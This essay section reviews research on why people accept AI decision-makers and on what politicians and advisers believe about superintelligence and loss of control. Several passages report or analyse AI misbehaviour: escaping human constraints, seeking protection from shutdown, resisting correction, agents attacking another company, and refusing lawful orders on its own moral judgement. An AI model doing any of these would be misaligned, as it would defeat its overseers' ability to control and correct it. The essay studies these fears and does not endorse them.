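The evidence is strongest that people accept AI when they think it is more capable. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, combines the results of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Each study compared people's preferences for AI and for humans at some task. Raters judged how capable AI seemed at the task and how much the task called for attention to the individual.

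In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, co-author Jackson Lu explains that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans and the task does not need to be personalised. People preferred it, for example, for forecasting a product's sales and working out the period of a painting. Defendants and patients want their individual circumstances considered, so greater accuracy would not make people prefer AI in courts or medicine unless they also came to believe that it could treat them as individuals.

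Two other meta-analyses also suggest that the task matters. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a slight average aversion to AI among 76,142 participants, about a fifth of a standard deviation. This aversion varied with the field and with the label researchers gave the AI. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) found that both an AI's capability and its role influenced acceptance.

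When a task has a correct answer, people may be willing to leave it to an AI simply because they believe it is accurate. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could leave questions about grammar, travel and images to an AI. Those who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were much more likely to do so. Participants revised their beliefs by only about half as much as the evidence warranted. People may therefore be slow to delegate to a system that has improved, and equally slow to stop relying on one that has got worse. But people have no need to consider an AI's motives when it answers a grammar question, so the experiment provides little evidence about delegation in courts or hospitals.

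### Impartiality and suspected motives

People sometimes prefer an AI to a human for enforcing rules because they think the AI has nothing to gain. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) told participants about companies that had appointed either an AI or a human executive to check that they kept to ethical standards. The companies paid their executives according to profits, so a human executive had a reason to overlook abuses.

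In a study about a bank, participants suspected an AI checker of ulterior motives less than a human one (3.02 against 4.36 on a 7-point scale). They also viewed the bank more favourably when it used the AI (5.24 against 4.21). The researchers had told participants that both checkers had completed the same training and would do the same work, so differences in how their abilities were described are unlikely to explain the result. Knowing that no bonus could tempt the AI was enough to make participants less suspicious, even if they did not think it cared about ethics.

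Another of these studies provides experimental evidence that beliefs about an AI's motives affect acceptance. Some of the 601 participants read that the checker had previously put financial gain before ethical guidelines. This lowered their willingness to buy the company's shoes by almost the same amount whether the checker was an AI (from 4.85 to 3.49) or a human (from 4.53 to 3.19). People can evidently hold a bad record against a machine as much as against a person, although some may have thought that the AI was faulty or that its makers had designed it to favour profit.

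The result also creates a problem for Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation. They had predicted that the AI's advantage would disappear once both checkers had a bad record, but it stayed at about 0.3 points. They point out that participants still suspected the human more, so the information had not made the two equally suspect. Part of the advantage may also have nothing to do with motives, since participants may have thought a computer more thorough.

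The preference for AI did not extend to deciding what the rules should be. In the final study, 302 Americans rated whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical results at a clothing company, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher numbers favoured the AI. When the job was to enforce existing labour standards, the average was 46.89, too close to 50 to show a preference either way. When the job was to decide what the standards should be, the average was 34.47, a clear preference for the human.

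Participants' explanations also depended on the AI's job. Thirty-five per cent mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives when its job was to enforce standards, compared with 18 per cent when its job was to set them. In the standard-setting case, 52 per cent said that moral questions need a human, because they involve emotion or are too subjective and complex. Participants seem to think that having no ulterior motives qualifies an AI to apply rules but not to choose them.

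Participants wanted a human to decide where the moral judgement was hardest. This counts against the idea that people accept AI decision-makers because they think them more moral, since AI should then be most welcome in those cases. There is better support for the idea that people accept AI because they believe it is impartial, at least when the human alternative has a conflict of interest. But this reason for accepting AI is fragile, because a person who thinks that a machine wants nothing may change her mind if she comes to expect a more intelligent one to have aims of its own.

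The participants in these studies were judging a company as customers, which is an important limitation for public policy. An asylum seeker or a benefits claimant has much more to lose from a wrong decision than someone buying shoes, and may care more about whether anyone will listen to an appeal than about whether the official is incorruptible.

### Keeping a human in charge

Many people would let AI do most of a task as long as a human had the final say. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks, from booking travel to support during emotional distress, in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Participants were more willing to delegate communication and travel than tasks involving health or their profession. In their own words, they often described an arrangement in which AI did much of the work while a person stayed involved,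 supervised it or made the final decision.

Participants who trusted the AI more at a task wanted more automation, but as in Myers and Everett's studies, that trust could reflect any of the three reasons for accepting an AI decision-maker. People also wanted more automation if they expected it to save them money, and less if they thought it would make their lives less fulfilling. For example, someone may write her own wedding speech even if she believes an AI would write a kinder and funnier one.

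The wish for human control may explain some of the lowest scores in Eriksson's survey, since the questions about sentencing and hiring specified that no human would review the decision. People might object less if a court used AI to recommend sentences but left the decision to a judge. But this arrangement only works if the judge can tell when a recommendation is wrong. Wheeler and colleagues cite earlier research in which explaining an AI's recommendations made people rely on them more but didn't make the joint decisions of person and AI more accurate, partly because people followed bad advice.

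A much more intelligent AI's decisions would be harder to review, because the reviewer might not understand its reasons. Participants in Eriksson's survey rated the acceptability of following AI advice at only 3.06 when no human could understand the reasoning, and 77 per cent called it risky. Greater intelligence could therefore make people less willing to accept an AI's decisions, even if they believe those decisions are better as a result.

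## What policymakers and their advisers believe

Legislators and officials, with help from their staff and outside technologists, decide whether a court may use AI or a company may release a more capable model. Researchers do not seem to have asked any of these people directly, in a published survey, whether a smarter AI would be safer or more moral. Existing surveys show that many officials want AI regulated and that many American security specialists think people could lose control of it. Politicians have publicly expressed several lay theories about AI, but these statements are weak evidence of what they believe.

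### Surveys of officials

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. They used random samples, but warn that officials who replied may differ from those who did not. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent.

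The officials answered questions about 15 possible policies and about AI's likely effects, such as job losses and surveillance. The question closest to the lay theories was whether the country would benefit from regulation ensuring that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Seventy-two per cent agreed, but people holding any of the lay theories could agree with this.

Republican and Democratic officials expected similar effects from AI but wanted different policies. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Hatz and colleagues found that Republicans' support for regulation was about 0.73 points lower than Democrats' on a five-point scale. The largest reliable party difference in expected effects, which concerned physical health, was half that size. Officials' expectations about AI's effects therefore explain little of the party gap in support for regulation.

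The rise in support for regulation between 2022 and 2023 is harder to interpret. Expectations about particular effects did not reliably change, but the share of officials who expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent. A general sense of danger may have increased support. Different officials answered each year, so the data can't show whether those who became more worried also became more supportive. Just over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and many might have had to improvise an answer about the morals of a superintelligence.

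Polling of British MPs is more limited. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports a YouGov survey of just over 100 MPs, in which 6 per cent, or about six people, thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI. The question was about the regulators' abilities, not how AI would behave.

A survey of American security specialists comes closest to the rebellion expectation. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports 111 completed surveys from 350 invitations, a response rate of about 32 per cent. Some 87 per cent of participants worked or had worked for the US government. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and had support from campaigners at the Future of Life Institute, so people who worry about AI may be overrepresented.

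Participants' median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent. They disagreed widely, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 15 to 75 per cent. Eighty-seven per cent put the probability at 10 per cent or more. Yet only 26 per cent gave a probability that high to an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill more than 10 million people before 2050. Since 87 − 26 = 61, roughly 61 per cent or more took loss of control seriously without giving such a catastrophe the same odds. (The figure is approximate because not everyone answered both questions.)

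Many of these specialists evidently don't think of losing control as a war with machines. In written answers, one worried about atrophied human skills and about people not understanding what they had outsourced to AI, problems an AI could cause without wanting anything. Others argued that people could still manage systems "without volition", which is close to the tool view. The most common fear, misuse by adversaries, also fits that view, and 72 per cent ranked it among the top three threats from AI.

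Ninety-six per cent of the specialists said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. They feared an accident more than any other outcome of using AI in nuclear command, so their insistence on human control does not show that they expect AI to rebel.

Researchers could ask officials more direct questions. The AIMS survey already asks the American public about AI's goals and friendliness, but *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) notes that the survey was not conducted with politicians or policymakers.

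### Donald Trump's remarks

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could cause human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then proposed ways to slow AI development. President Trump replied on social media on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026).

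This fits the tool view best, because it makes safety depend on who controls the technology. Trump also wrote "Whoever wins AI, wins", which assumes that AI will serve its owner. In the post, he comes close to inferring goodness from intelligence, though in a president rather than a machine. He may have meant only that a clever president can control AI companies, since he then mentioned the government's criminal and regulatory power over them.

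Trump made other reassuring remarks that month. He expected AI to bring "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, 2026), a prediction that fits any of the lay theories. A week later he insisted that robots would not be attacking humans any time soon (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026), which rejects the expectation that AI will rebel, at least for the near future.

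On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations that US documents would call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*). He signed an order to that effect a week later. On 8 October, he called anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY" (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*).

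The new name could affect public opinion, since many people start from the word "intelligence" when they draw conclusions about AI. Participants rated a ChatGPT-like system slightly more moral but much more dangerous when Myers and Everett told them it had become superintelligent. If the name has a similar effect, it may frighten people whom Trump wants to reassure. Or people may treat it as a brand and ignore its meaning. A pollster could test this by asking everyone the same question, but using "artificial intelligence" for half of them and "super intelligence" for the other half.

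By mid-October Trump sounded more cautious. Kommersant's *Трамп согласился с необходимостью «присмотра» за ИИ* (2026) reported that he accepted the need to watch over AI's development so that it doesn't gain excessive influence. *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT, reported that he did not want AI to become "too super". Both reports are in Russian, so these may not be his exact words.

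The phrase "too super" suggests that AI becomes dangerous above some level of intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the benevolence expectation. Trump may have meant that a very intelligent machine would escape control, or that it would give too much power to whoever owned it. He could also still think that a strong president should oversee AI.

### Other politicians and a Chinese party journal

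Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban AI companies from developing superintelligence. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* on 10 September that Sanders was planning a bill to do this, and he and Representative Greg Casar introduced one later that month. The proposal rules out relying on a superintelligence to be good. But people could support it without expecting a superintelligence to rebel, because one that obeyed its owners perfectly could still put millions of people out of work.

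A November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, is closer to the rebellion expectation. It warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could threaten human survival. These warnings resemble Bostrom's argument more than they resemble the films. The essay is good evidence of what the party will publish, but weaker evidence of what its leaders privately expect.

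American legislators sometimes use the language of rebellion while blaming people. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Senator Josh Hawley wrote of "AI models going rogue", but LaCasse reports that he called the company's conduct "reckless". *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (Hale, 2026), which is about lawmakers' demands for guardrails, also mixes the two in its headline. The monster is rebelling, but the headline is alarming mainly because the warning comes from the monster's maker.

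*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that at a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026, Congressman John McGuire of Virginia feared that an AI could stop American forces from taking lethal action because of its conclusions about "moral" behaviour. A person with this fear could hold both the benevolence and rebellion expectations, believing that an AI would disobey because of its morals. They might then want more control over a smarter AI because they expect it to be more moral.

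McGuire may instead have been thinking of the companies that make AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe how contract negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon had broken down earlier that year over autonomous weapons targeting and mass surveillance. A model that refused to help with an attack might be following its developer's rules, and a congressman who objected to that would be worried about a company's power over the armed forces.

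British ministers have said little about what an AI might want. In a written answer in March 2026, the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan said that models could behave in "unintended or unforeseen ways" and that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). His answer describes a malfunction more than a deliberate revolt. The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for peers, describes the routes to loss of control as theoretical and their likelihood as uncertain.

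Others in Parliament have been more explicit. Lovkush's *A pause on superintelligent AI?* reproduces an argument from a House of Lords debate that a superintelligence might eliminate humans if it "decided that we were an obstacle", and that it might learn that resources and protection from shutdown would help it reach its goals. Bostrom describes instrumental convergence in almost the same terms. More than 100 parliamentarians have backed a campaign that compares superintelligent AI with nuclear weapons, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Because nuclear weapons have no aims, the comparison conveys great danger but no particular lay theory.

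### Technologists who advise governments

Governments get many of their ideas about AI from the people who build or study it. Several of the American security specialists complained that officials lack the expertise to check what companies tell them. The technologists' theories may therefore influence policy with little scrutiny, even though technologists disagree with one another.

Elon Musk, who owns an AI company and advised Trump in 2025, has made the best-known case that seeking the truth would make AI safe. He told Fox News in April 2023 that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. This resembles the benevolence expectation, but it depends on making the AI curious as well as intelligent. It is also not very reassuring, since biologists find mice interesting and still experiment on them. In September 2026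 Musk endorsed Amodei's proposal to slow development, The New Daily reports, so he does not seem to think the industry can rely on curiosity to make AI safe.

In a September 2019 *Scientific American* article, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence brings no wish to dominate. They wrote that humans have this drive because of how they evolved, and that AI has no such history. Their argument agrees with the orthogonality thesis and answers people who expect a machine to want to rule, but it is a weaker answer to Bostrom's argument from instrumental convergence.

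Other advisers have told legislators that greater intelligence brings danger. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told senators in September 2026 that Congress had about a year to act, according to Stan. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights began its questioning of the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy by quoting Stephen Hawking's prediction that humans "would be superseded". Because committees choose their witnesses, legislators' existing suspicions partly determine what they hear about superintelligence.

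Companies' documents can also show what technologists expect. According to The New Daily, Microsoft's draft code of conduct would require its AI never to resist correction or shutdown. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, said Microsoft would use the final code to train its models. If Microsoft's leaders were sure that intelligence alone would make a system accept correction, they would have less reason to train it to do so. But Microsoft also has a reason to publish the code whatever its leaders believe, because it reassures customers and regulators.

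A confident adviser may not have considered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, or people who find the danger implausible may not bother to read about it. Dreksler and colleagues found that even AI researchers disagree about whether feelings would make an AI more moral, so a government can find a qualified adviser to support almost any lay theory.

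### Why a speech is weak evidence of belief

Politicians often rely on other people's words. An MP who opened a House of Commons debate on AI safety thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI for helping him prepare, as the transcript published by Westminster Brief shows. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that another campaign group, ControlAI, had drawn up, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Both MPs may agree with every word, but the wording is better evidence of the campaigners' theory of AI than of the MPs' own.

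Lobbying can also lead many lawmakers to sign a statement. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes her meetings with British parliamentarians on ControlAI's behalf. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that after sixteen months the group had 125 signatures on a statement recognising the risk of extinction from AI. Some signatories were probably persuaded, but others may have thought that signing would do them no harm and would please worried constituents.

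Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators and 120 members of the House (about 28 per cent) in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The count covers only what legislators had said, which may differ from what they believe. Anthropic's model Claude did the first grading, and Amram checked the House results less thoroughly than the Senate results.

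A legislator's speech may be weak evidence of what the legislator believes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 per cent of legislators privately expect a superintelligence to turn against humans, and that 90 per cent of them say so in public. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the other legislators say the same because voters like to hear it. Then 36 per cent of all legislators (0.4 × 0.9) say it and believe it, and another 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6) say it without believing it. Hearing a legislator say this should raise one's estimate that the legislator believes it only from 40 to 50 per cent.

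A statement is better evidence of what the speaker believes when the speaker has something to lose by making it. A senator who contradicts her party or an important donor, for example, has less reason to be insincere. Trump's October remarks are slightly better evidence than his September ones because they fit poorly with what he had said before. But he also had a political reason to change his tone. A week earlier, a Reuters/Ipsos poll had found that most voters thought his administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

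Private records would be stronger evidence, especially memos and minutes that officials did not expect anyone to publish. An early draft of a bill could show which danger its drafters had in mind before they began bargaining over it. Confidential interviews would also help. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), each researcher spoke for 40 to 60 minutes, remained anonymous and could review their quotations before publication. Officials and legislative staff might speak more freely on the same terms.

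Campaigners' accounts of private meetings are less useful for learning what policymakers and their advisers believe, because staff have a reason to be polite and the campaigner has usually explained the danger of AI before hearing their views on it. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, for example, draws on about 50 to 70 such meetings that one campaigner had in 2023.

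### Whether these beliefs drive decisions

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that officials' beliefs about AI matter as much as the technology itself. They draw on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1976 that many conflicts arise because leaders misread each other's intentions. A government that mistakes a neighbour's defensive weapons for a threat may start an arms race that neither country wanted. The same could happen with AI if officials misjudged what a system would do. But the survey measured opinions, not decisions, so it can't show how much those opinions matter.

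Policymakers who believe AI is dangerous can still support moving quickly because of competition. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon chose speed while accepting that AI might not do what people want. Even an official who feared an AI rebellion could support this strategy if she feared China more.

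Events also seem to influence policymakers. According to LaCasse, sources close to the negotiations said that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for an AI safety bill that two Republican senators and one Democrat were drafting in September. His warning may have persuaded the senators that AI was more dangerous than they had thought, or it may equally have made inaction look bad two months before an election. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes widespread alarm, but public alarm is consistent with either explanation.

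Whether the alarm leads to a law depends on other interests. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that Congress had not agreed on what to do despite the warnings, and reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks. A company may back a bill because it fears its own technology or because it prefers this bill to a stricter one. City AM reports that in Britain the campaigners for stricter rules also urged the prime minister to resist American pressure against those rules.

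Policymakers' actions sometimes conflict with their public statements, even within a few days. On 10 September, Israel Hayom (2026) reported that the White House had asked leading developers to submit their models for voluntary government testing up to 30 days before release. Four days later, Trump wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a smart president. Anyone predicting policy from that post would not have expected the tests. His officials may be more worried than he is, or they may want to know whether the models could help an enemy, a concern that fits the view of AI as a tool.

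What policymakers propose can reveal more about their beliefs than whether they support regulation. The Republican Nathaniel Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu have proposed that developers of powerful models install "kill switches". A kill switch is most useful if a system might act on its own, and much less useful against a fraudster using a chatbot that follows instructions. However, an engineer might want one only to stop a malfunction.

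These cases suggest that beliefs about AI affect which dangers officials look for and which remedies they consider, while competition, events, industry and party have more influence on whether they act. An experiment could test this by asking legislative staff whether they support a bill to delay a more capable model by three months. The researchers would randomly vary whether tests had found that more capable models treat people better, whether China was close behind, whether leading AI companies supported the bill, and which party had proposed it. If the test results changed support for the bill much less than the other details, correcting officials' lay theories would probably have little effect on their decisions.
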